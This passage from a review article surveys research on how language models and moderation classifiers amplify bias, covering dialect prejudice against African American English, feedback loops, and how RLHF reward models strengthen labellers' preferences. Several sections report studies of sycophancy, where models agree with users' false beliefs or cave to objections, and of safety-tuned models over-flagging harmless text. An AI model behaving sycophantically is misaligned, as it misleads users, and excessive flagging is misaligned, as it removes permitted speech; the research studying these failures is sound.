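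- *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that larger language models in a family mostly showed bigger gaps between social groups when a question compared the groups directly. When the questions considered each group separately, the gaps were close to zero at any size.

Only the first of these compares a model's bias with the bias in its training data, and its models generate pictures instead of learning labels. The other two suggest that models do not reliably become fairer as they get larger, but even a gap that grows with model size may still be smaller than the gap in the data.

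### Learning from earlier models' labels

When a model's answers become training labels for the next model, amplification can accumulate. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a dataset that gains m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples in each round. Suppose each new model adds at most δ to the bias in its training data. Eventually, a share k/(m + k) of the data carries the models' extra bias, b, so

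b ≤ δ + b × k/(m + k), which gives b ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

The total bias can reach twice δ if models produce half of the new labels, and five times δ if they produce 80%. It therefore stays bounded as long as people keep labelling, but the bound is useful only if δ is small.

δ was small in a set of small photographs, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labeled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels were model-made, and by 0.3 when 50% were. The models also became more accurate as the dataset grew.

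The activity photographs that Zhao and colleagues used gave a very different result. In activities where 60% to 80% of the people were women, the average was 70%, but the first model already predicted women in 90% of cases. With a δ of 20 points, even the smaller bound, twice δ, allows a share above 100%. After 16 rounds, the share of women predicted was 97% when models made 80% of the labels, and 95% when they made half. In activities where most people were men, the predictions shifted towards men.

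Harmless posts in a dialect could stay mislabeled in the same way. Suppose a student flags all of them as toxic, and its labels make up half of the next training set. If new, fairer annotators supply the other half and flag only 10%, the combined labels are still 55% "toxic", so the next student also flags all of these posts. The fairer annotators would have to supply more than about 56% of the labels on those posts to bring the "toxic" share below 50%.

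Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences from a collection that included toxic ones. When the model sampled from its probabilities, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion instead, the share fell to 11.5%, compared with 23% in the original human text. The most likely completion is usually harmless, so amplification can also make toxicity rarer. Searching made repetition worse, raising the average number of quotation marks from 2.5 to 5.7. Deliberately overfitting the model reduced the final average to 0.8, which fits Nakkiran and Bansal's finding that networks that memorise their training data reproduce its proportions.

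In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeated the process with text instead of labels, using a newer model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 biographies from 28 occupations, had it write new ones, and trained it on those for five rounds. Their gap score averages the squared differences between the rates at which the model recognises men's and women's occupations. When the model continued biographies that people had begun, the score rose from 13.2 to 20.4 in the fourth round and was 19.4 in the fifth. The model became better at predicting its training text, but by then it had written most of that text itself.

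When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5. By the end, the model's accuracy in recognising occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%, so the score may have fallen because the model was getting worse at the task. Restarting each round from the original model instead of the latest one lowered the peak to 18.3 for the continued biographies but raised it to 19.7 for those written from examples.

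## Do large language models judge dialect and identity more fairly than older toxicity classifiers?

A language model already associates certain dialects and social groups with certain traits before it is trained on toxicity labels. When it departs from its supervisor's bias, it may therefore move towards its own bias instead of the target labels.

A simple way to picture this is to treat pretraining as a stock of extra labels. Suppose pretraining leads a student to give harmless posts in African American English (AAE) a 40% chance of being toxic, and this estimate carries as much weight as 200 labels. If the supervisor then labels n such posts and flags a share s of them, the student's new estimate is

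(n × s + 200 × 0.4) ÷ (n + 200)

| Share the supervisor flags | Student's estimate after 100 labels | After 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 13% |
| 60% | 47% | 58% |

With 100 labels from the harsher supervisor, the student's estimate falls below 50%, so it flags none of the posts. The student still has a bias, though a milder one than its supervisor's, but its lack of flags would look like successful correction. With 100 labels from the fairer supervisor, the student's estimate is three times its supervisor's rate. A model that judges posts from a prompt alone gets no labels, so its estimate stays at 40%.

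Most of the evidence compares the fairness of newer systems with older ones, or of larger models with smaller ones of the same kind. Neither comparison shows whether a student is fairer than its own supervisor. Some newer moderation models are much better at recognising harmless mentions of social groups, but *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* found that bias against AAE has persisted. Model size has had no consistent effect on fairness.

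### What a model infers about the speaker

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested models for prejudice without mentioning race. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE and their translations into standard American English, and put each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then compared how likely the model was to continue with each of 37 adjectives:

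score = average of log [P(adjective | AAE version) ÷ P(adjective | standard version)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2.4% after an AAE tweet and 2% after its translation, that pair scores about 0.18. The researchers repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects and averaged the results.

GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two early language models, associated African American English (AAE) most strongly with the adjectives "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4 associated it most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". But when the prompt described a person as Black, GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues use "covert" for prejudice that dialect triggers and "overt" for prejudice that appears when a prompt names the group.

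The measure used to compare models of different sizes was the average score of the adjectives that Americans most often applied to Black people in a 1933 survey, minus the average score of the other adjectives. A higher number means stronger stereotypes.

| Model family | Covert, smallest version | Covert, largest version | Overt, smallest version | Overt, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
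| RoBERTa | 0.118 | 0.166 | −0.058 | −0.090 |
| T5 | 0.005 | 0.113 | 0.088 | −0.091 |

Hofmann and colleagues concluded that larger models have more covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. That is true of RoBERTa and T5, but GPT-2 barely changed on either measure across a 13-fold increase in parameters. The overall trend also depends on GPT-3.5, which is much larger than the others but belongs to a different family and was trained on human feedback.

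Results from T5 suggest that covert prejudice might grow with model size partly because a model has to recognise a dialect before it can link the dialect to stereotypes. The smallest version was poor at predicting AAE text and associated it with a mixture of good and bad traits, including "faithful" and "loyal". Larger versions predicted AAE much better and associated it with the usual stereotypes.

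The translations changed vocabulary as well as grammar, which could account for some of the difference. In one published example, "guy" replaces the "-a" spelling of the n-word. But the researchers also tested features of AAE separately, such as the habitual "be" and "ain't", and each one evoked the stereotypes. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against all non-standard text adequately explained the results.

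Another experiment is closer to moderation because the models had to make a yes-or-no decision. They read a statement by a person accused of an unspecified crime and chose whether to convict or acquit. The statements were the same tweets as before, so they contained no evidence about any crime.

| Model | Convicted after AAE statement | Convicted after standard statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
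| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 3.7 points |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 11.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 18.0 points |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 14.5 points |

The newer models convicted less often but treated the two dialects more differently. The newer and older models also differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot show which of these changes widened the difference.

Training on human feedback seems to have removed only the overt prejudice. Overt stereotype strength fell from 0.135 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to −0.119 in GPT-3.5. Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but the change was not statistically significant. An auditor who tested GPT-3.5 only with sentences that name a group could therefore have missed the covert prejudice.

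All of these models are now old. The trial experiment also measured judgments of guilt, not toxicity, and a model that judges a speaker negatively won't necessarily flag the speaker's writing as toxic.

### The same problem in two dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested more recent models on three sets of parallel texts. The first pairs AAE tweets with standard English versions written by people. The second pairs passages with versions in five dialects, produced by a rule-based program. The third has about 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each in both AAE and standard English.

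The models' difficulty with AAE does not seem to come from failing to recognise what the texts are about. Yang compared texts using an embedding model, which represents them as lists of numbers that are close together when their meanings are similar. On a scale where identical texts score 1, AAE tweets and their rewrites averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

Even so, every model solved fewer problems when they were in AAE. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned step by step.

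| Family | Smaller model: standard / AAE | Gap | Larger model: standard / AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1% / 86.7% | 3.4 points | 91.1% / 88.0% | 3.1 points |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9% / 59.7% | 4.2 points | 66.7% / 65.1% | 1.6 points |
| Llama 3 | 55.9% / 50.2% | 5.7 points | 73.7% / 69.3% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen 3 | 81.1% / 79.6% | 1.5 points | 92.3% / 87.9% | 4.4 points |

The larger model had a smaller gap in three families and a larger one in Qwen, with or without step-by-step reasoning. If errors are counted instead, only Gemma clearly improved with size. The larger Llama made 17% more errors in AAE than in standard English, compared with 13% more for the smaller one. The larger Qwen made 57% more, compared with 8% more for the smaller one. Both GPT-5.5 models made about a third more.

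These are differences in reasoning accuracy, not bias gaps. They matter for moderation because a model that understands AAE less well has less information for deciding whether a post is friendly.

Yang looked for the cause of the accuracy gap at several stages. Tokenisers, which split text into the pieces a model reads, cut AAE into slightly more pieces per word. But when nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters read the problems one character at a time, the gap narrowed in four and widened in five. So the way models split words can't be the whole explanation.

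For all nine models, a simple linear classifier given only the model's internal state just before its answer also identified the problem's dialect at least 99% of the time. Even a model with 1 billion parameters therefore has the feature it would need to copy a supervisor's penalty on AAE, as the theory of fixed features assumes, though this doesn't show that the model uses the feature. The AAE versions all come from one benchmark, so the classifier may partly detect that benchmark's way of writing AAE.

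Yang also tested how the models learn by calculating each text's gradient, the direction in which training on that text would push the model's parameters. The gradients of an AAE problem and its standard English version had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English problem changed its gradient about as much as converting it to AAE did.

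This could make dialect bias harder to correct, because Lang and colleagues' theory requires a student to treat AAE posts like their equivalents in other varieties of English. If training on the two versions moves the model's weights in different directions, what it learns from one may not carry over to the other. But these gradients come from predicting the text, so they partly reflect spelling and grammar. Gradients from predicting a toxicity label might be more alike.

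Yang also tested ten reward models and found no stable preference between the dialects. On average, they favoured the standard version of programming problems and the AAE version of logic and planning problems.

### What models read before they see any labels

Models' associations with AAE presumably come from their pretraining text, which contains very little AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of pretraining text with Blodgett and colleagues' dialect detector. The detector classified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE in most of the collections, and 0.0009% in a collection of educational text.

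Even these figures are probably too high. Three AAE speakers read 1,054 texts, most of which the detector had picked out of a widely used collection called C4, and found that many contained no features of AAE. They found such features in 44.7% of the texts that the detector gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The detector was trained on tweets, and these results suggest it is unreliable on other kinds of text.

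Some of the AAE in models' training data is imitation. The readers thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies that used AAE-like language in their marketing. About 12% of the documents that the detector found in this version shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. The readers rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed with each other on this no more often than they would by chance.

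Developers usually filter the text used to train language models. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, quality or toxicity, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English (AAE) than the English typical of white Americans. If a developer filters with an older toxicity classifier that mistakes ordinary AAE for abuse, the newer model trains on less ordinary AAE, even if it never trains on the classifier's labels.

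The study examined only the training data, so it doesn't measure how much prejudice these omissions cause in models. Adding AAE text indiscriminately might not help, since some of the AAE text online is mockery and caricature.

### Newer moderation models and harmless sentences

The evidence of progress is clearer for identity terms and reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues, who all have ties to a moderation company, ran five openly available systems on a public set of test sentences. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech, for example by mentioning a social group, condemning someone else's hateful remark or using a reclaimed slur. The hateful ones contain no slurs or swearing.

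The table shows the English results for four of the systems. The first is an older type of classifier, and the others are guard models, which are language models trained to detect harmful requests and responses. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
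| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The older classifier could barely tell hateful sentences from harmless ones, while all three guard models did much better. But PolyGuard, which ranked the sentences best, also flagged the largest number of harmless ones. A higher threshold would have cleared some of them but missed more hate. A newer system can therefore be better than an older one at telling hateful posts from harmless ones and still remove more harmless posts.

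Reclaimed slurs are still difficult to classify. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the harmless sentences that contained them, compared with roughly 60% or more for the classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2021. The sentences have been public since then, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

The larger of two Qwen3Guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences than the smaller one in all 11 languages tested. In nine languages, its average AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the smaller model. In Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, however, the AUC hardly changed, and the larger model missed more of the hateful sentences (63% compared with 50% in Arabic, and 77% compared with 72% in Hindi). The difference between the highest and lowest AUC across languages was 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.29 for the larger one.

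The same could happen with dialects, since a larger model might improve on most English posts without improving on AAE. Sabadin and colleagues give no separate results for AAE. Their false-positive rates don't measure a bias gap either, because all of the harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, with no ordinary ones for comparison.

The results also depend on how one counts the guard models' answers. Qwen3Guard can label a sentence "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the table counts only "unsafe" as a flag. If "controversial" also counts, the smaller model flagged at least 78% of the harmless English sentences. A platform that sends controversial posts to human reviewers would give them a lot of work, and one that removes such posts automatically would be harsher than the old classifier.

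### Does instruction tuning make models flag more or less?

Most language models used as moderators or annotators have had instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and suitable responses. Many have also been trained on people's preferences. Either kind of training could change how likely a model is to label a post toxic.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Zhang (2025) in which two kinds of training had opposite effects on abuse detection. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had only instruction tuning, flagged too little text as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had also learned from human feedback, flagged too much. Zhang attributed the under-flagging to training data in which most examples were not abusive, and the over-flagging to safety training that rewarded caution.

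That rule does not hold for every model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on labeling tweets for hate speech and offensiveness.

| Model | Other tweets labelled hate speech | Hate speech missed | Other tweets labelled offensive | Offensive tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 23.9% | 31.6% | 3.1% | 72.9% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 60.4% | 5.1% | 16.5% | 31.2% |
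| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 53.3% | 6.5% | 18.1% | 26.3% |

Mistral and Qwen flagged far too many tweets as hate speech. Zephyr, which Kotte describes as heavily trained on preferences, missed most of the offensive tweets. Preference training evidently does not always make a model more cautious, and its effect may depend on which responses people preferred. But the three models have different pretraining, and Kotte did not test versions without instruction tuning, so something other than preference training may explain the differences.

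Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, which matched the true share because its false positives and missed cases cancelled out. An overall total could hide bias against a dialect in the same way, if a model flagged too many AAE posts and too few others.

Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. Mistral labelled 65% to 75% of the tweets as hate speech across four prompts, including one that stressed safety and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

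A model that wrongly flags 60% of tweets is not necessarily biased against any group, because it might make that error equally often for AAE and other varieties of English. Kotte did not compare dialects. The results do show that two language models of the same size can make opposite errors, so one model's fairness is a poor guide to another's.

### When spelling mistakes look like bias

Auditors increasingly ask a language model to judge whether a text is biased, but the model may react to the spelling instead of the meaning. Ryu, Lee and colleagues tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) with 3,822 machine-written answers to questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and asks which one lacked stamina. A judge had to decide whether each answer favoured one of two named people or neither.

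The researchers then added typing errors to a little over a quarter of the words, without intending to change the meaning, and asked the judges again.

| Judge | Changed from neutral to favouring someone | Changed from favouring someone to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The misspellings reversed about 11% of Llama's neutral verdicts. GPT-5.4's verdicts changed far less often, and almost equally in both directions. No two judges come from the same model family, so this comparison does not show whether size or something else made the better ones more stable.

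Internet slang had nearly the same effect as particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, so the effect did not depend on the exact form of the noise. An audit that uses a weak judge could therefore report more bias in a dialect's posts just because they contain more unconventional spellings. Adding similar misspellings to the standard English posts would help reveal this.

Noise is unlikely to explain all of the findings on AAE. In Yang's experiments, converting problems to AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Ryu and colleagues used artificial errors rather than real dialect and did not check whether the judges moved towards the stereotyped person or the other one. Their judges were also looking for bias in a text rather than toxicity.

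### Comparing a student with its supervisor

All these experiments tested finished models without comparing them with the people or models that supplied their training labels. The experiments can show that a model is biased, but not whether it learned the bias from those labels, amplified it or acquired it in pretraining.

Kath and colleagues describe one comparison between classifiers and their supervisors, on the related task of detecting bias in news articles. Horych (2025) had three language models label text, then trained classifiers on the majority label for each of 48,330 examples. The classifiers scored 5% to 9% higher than the language models that supervised them on a measure of how well predictions correlate with the correct labels. This improvement does not show whether any gap between groups changed.

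Voting may have helped, since the language models had different political leanings that could partly cancel out. Bias against AAE is harder to remove this way if most models share it. If three models each wrongly flag 30% of harmless AAE posts and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority vote is wrong on about 22%. If all three flag the same posts, perhaps because those posts contain the same word, the majority vote is still wrong on 30%.

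## Does training on human preferences strengthen the bias of the people who gave them?

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences in two steps. A reward model learns from people's choices between responses, and a language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Even if the reward model copies the labellers' bias exactly, the second step can make that bias much stronger or weaken it, and experiments have found both effects.

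### How a 55% preference becomes an 88% habit

Suppose labellers compare two equally good replies to a user who writes in African American English (AAE), one in AAE and one in mainstream English. They choose the mainstream reply 55% of the time, whereas unbiased labellers would choose it half the time.

Most reward models assume that the difference between two scores equals the log of the odds that people choose one response over the other (the Bradley-Terry model). The odds here are 55 to 45, so an accurate reward model scores the mainstream reply higher by δ = ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The bias has not grown yet, because that difference reproduces the labellers' 55% preference.

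In the second step, the developer wants high scores but also wants the model to stay close to its starting point. Training therefore maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × log [π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to that response, π is the trained model's probability, and β sets the penalty for drifting. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total, so the expression must have the same value for every response. Rearranging it gives

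π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two responses by exp(δ/β), which is about 7.4 when δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Mainstream replies, if the starting model gives 50% | If it gives 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

If β = 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, training makes it reproduce the labellers' proportions. As β approaches zero, it almost always gives the higher-scoring reply, like a classifier that turns a 55% probability into a "yes". The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

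The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives the biased response. If it does so only 0.1% of the time, multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that to 0.7%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that this kind of amplification nearly disappears when a model has high confidence in what it has learned. A stronger model may therefore be less affected by a bias towards answers that contradict what it has learned, but its knowledge is little help against a dialect preference, which isn't a question of fact.

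When a real difference in quality outweighs the labellers' bias, the trained model can choose the better reply more often than they do. Suppose the AAE reply deserves a reward 0.5 higher than the other reply, but the labellers' bias cuts that lead to 0.3. The labellers then choose the worse reply 43% of the time. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β = 0.1, after training it gives the worse one only 5% of the time. Without the labellers' bias, it would do so 0.7% of the time.

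### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on matching texts in mainstream English and African American English (AAE). They started with 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a preferred response and a rejected one, almost all in mainstream English. A program converted the prompts and responses to AAE using ten grammar rules and ten rules for spellings that reflect pronunciation. AAE speakers had checked the rules in earlier work.

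All 17 models picked the preferred response less often when the text was in African American English (AAE) than when it was in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored a refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but scored a reply that disclosed the PIN higher when it was in AAE.

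The researchers also compared how each model scored the same response in the two dialects. On the converted texts, every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in AAE and their mainstream versions. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference.

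The converted texts may exaggerate the bias, because they can sound unnatural. In the earlier checks, linguistics students who speak AAE rated the naturalness of texts with the converted spellings at only 3 out of 5. But the human-written texts are also a poor test, because they had no prompts and looked little like chatbot responses. Yang's results are also evidence against a uniform penalty on AAE, because the preferred dialect changed with the task.

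Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models would steer conversations towards mainstream English. For each prompt, they had 17 models score replies in African American English (AAE) and in mainstream English. All 17 scored the mainstream replies higher, even when the prompt was in AAE (by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations). A chatbot trained on these scores would probably learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. Some of those users may want that. In a study the paper cites, AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

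Two of the reward models, both from the InternLM2 family, differed greatly in size. The larger one was more accurate on mainstream English (89% against 83%), but accuracy fell by 4 points in AAE for both. The larger one also favoured mainstream replies to AAE prompts more strongly, by 0.69 standard deviations against 0.42. A single pair is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that a stronger reward model is fairer. Burns and colleagues' results on preferences are no more encouraging, since larger students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between their supervisors' performance and their own ceiling.

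These results don't show whether the labellers were biased, or whether the reward models amplified their bias. Nobody labelled the AAE versions. The researchers assumed that the original preferences still applied after conversion. Some of those preferences came from pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's, rather than from people. The reward models could have acquired their bias in pretraining, or they could be worse at AAE because their training data contain so little of it. The study tested only the reward models, so it doesn't measure what a chatbot would learn from their scores.

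### Do people prefer responses that agree with them?

There is more evidence on both steps for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses in terms of 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but a 56% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, slightly more than in the example above.

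The researchers also showed crowdworkers two responses to a user's misconception, one correcting it with an explanation and the other agreeing persuasively. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else, so those who preferred agreement were not simply rewarding flattery of themselves, though some may have shared the misconception.

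*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets. The researchers used a language model to judge how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

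| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 10.6 points | 14.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 8.6 points | 14.2 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | 4.1 points | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate, which is a fair description of HH-RLHF. In Chatbot Arena, however, people favoured agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. Community Alignment shows that the bias is not universal, though the datasets differ in too many ways to say why. The responses in each pair could also differ in quality, so the gaps can't be attributed to agreement alone.

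### What the second step does to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's wrong answer and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

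They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. Increasing the number of candidates strengthens the optimisation, much like lowering β. As the number grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement had the higher average score and fell on the others.

Average scores don't always predict whether training will amplify or correct the bias, because strong optimisation favours the few responses with the highest scores. Suppose every response that corrects the user scores 0.2, while 99% of those that agree score 0 and the other 1% score 1. Training lowers the odds of agreement by about a sixth when the penalty's weight, β, is 1, but multiplies them by about 30 when β is 0.1. Weakening the penalty could therefore turn correction into amplification even if the labels stayed the same.

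Claude 2's reward model also gave mixed results. When Sharma and colleagues used it for best-of-N sampling, the selected answers became less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, that kind of sycophancy increased, as did the tendency to praise work that the user liked. Even where best-of-N sampling reduced sycophancy, the reduction was larger when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input. As in the example of the better AAE reply, a biased score can improve a model, but not enough.

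When a language model supplies the preferences, its instructions can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using an automated judge whose scoring rules stressed either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained with rules stressing the value agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained with rules stressing its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

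### A bias that the labels do not show

A model can become more sycophantic even if the preferred responses in its training data are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

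The developers had used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In about half of the pairs, the preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. No person or judge chose between them. Across the whole dataset, the preferred responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

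But the larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO seems to have taught OLMo to resemble the larger model and differ from the smaller one in general, even in a habit that rarely appeared in the pairs. After training on these pairs alone, OLMo gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and rejected responses were swapped. Removing the 60,000 examples most closely associated with the behaviour did not reduce it. An audit of the labels would have missed the problem and might also miss a dialect bias that spread in this way, though Blank and colleagues tested only sycophancy.

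The outcome depended on which models wrote the responses. In Tülu 3, another open model, sycophancy fell slightly after preference training on responses from a varied pool of models, but more than doubled when the researchers instead used responses from the same two models as before.

### Is feedback training the cause?

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested models before and after training on human preferences. They asked factual questions that the models could answer, but added arguments for a wrong answer and attributed them to other AI models. Across four model families and three kinds of pressure, the untuned version gave in at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. Under one kind of pressure, a Qwen model gave in 92% of the time before tuning and 38% afterwards.

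This is good evidence that models can learn during pretraining to give in, and that later training sometimes reduces the tendency. The reduction may not come from preference labels, because the tuned versions had also learned from examples of good responses. Giving in to a group of AI models may also differ from flattering a user. Hofmann and colleagues found similarly uneven results on race, with only overt prejudice lower after feedback training.

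### Model size and newer models

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that early work by Perez and colleagues (2022) suggested that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. Their tests were mostly multiple-choice questions from users who had first described their own views.

Later evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues found that larger models were often more sycophantic in the families they tested. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the opposite among small open models that score images against descriptions, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date. All the models favoured the user's side, but the upward trend in this bias since 2024 was small and not statistically significant.

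Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 recent models. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. The models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed.

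An instruction to put accuracy first cut the rate of sycophancy from 27% to 3% for GPT-6-Astra and from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both models could evidently avoid most of these failures but did not by default. The same instruction made Gemini ignore or misrepresent what users had said about their feelings in 42% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this side effect, but Gemini was still sycophantic in 25% of conversations.

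## What corrects a systematic bias in labels, and what does each remedy need?

Telling a chatbot to put accuracy first can make it less sycophantic because it has already learned the facts. But a student that has learned to flag harmless posts in African American English (AAE) may never have learned to label them correctly, and more labels from the same supervisor will not teach it to. Every remedy therefore uses information other than the supervisor's labels: which posts are in the dialect, the correct labels for some posts, or what the student learned in pretraining.

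### Hiding the dialect from the student

A student that cannot recognise AAE cannot penalise it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to make a small neural network blind to dialect. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier uses these numbers to predict toxicity, and another, the adversary, uses them to predict dialect. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the rest of the network to minimise

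α × toxicity loss + (1 − α) × dialect loss

The dialect loss is lowest when the adversary predicts dialect at chance level. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so most of the weight was on hiding the dialect.

They trained the classifiers on the Founta and Davidson sets and also tested them on 20,000 new tweets associated with African American users. They assumed all of these tweets were harmless.

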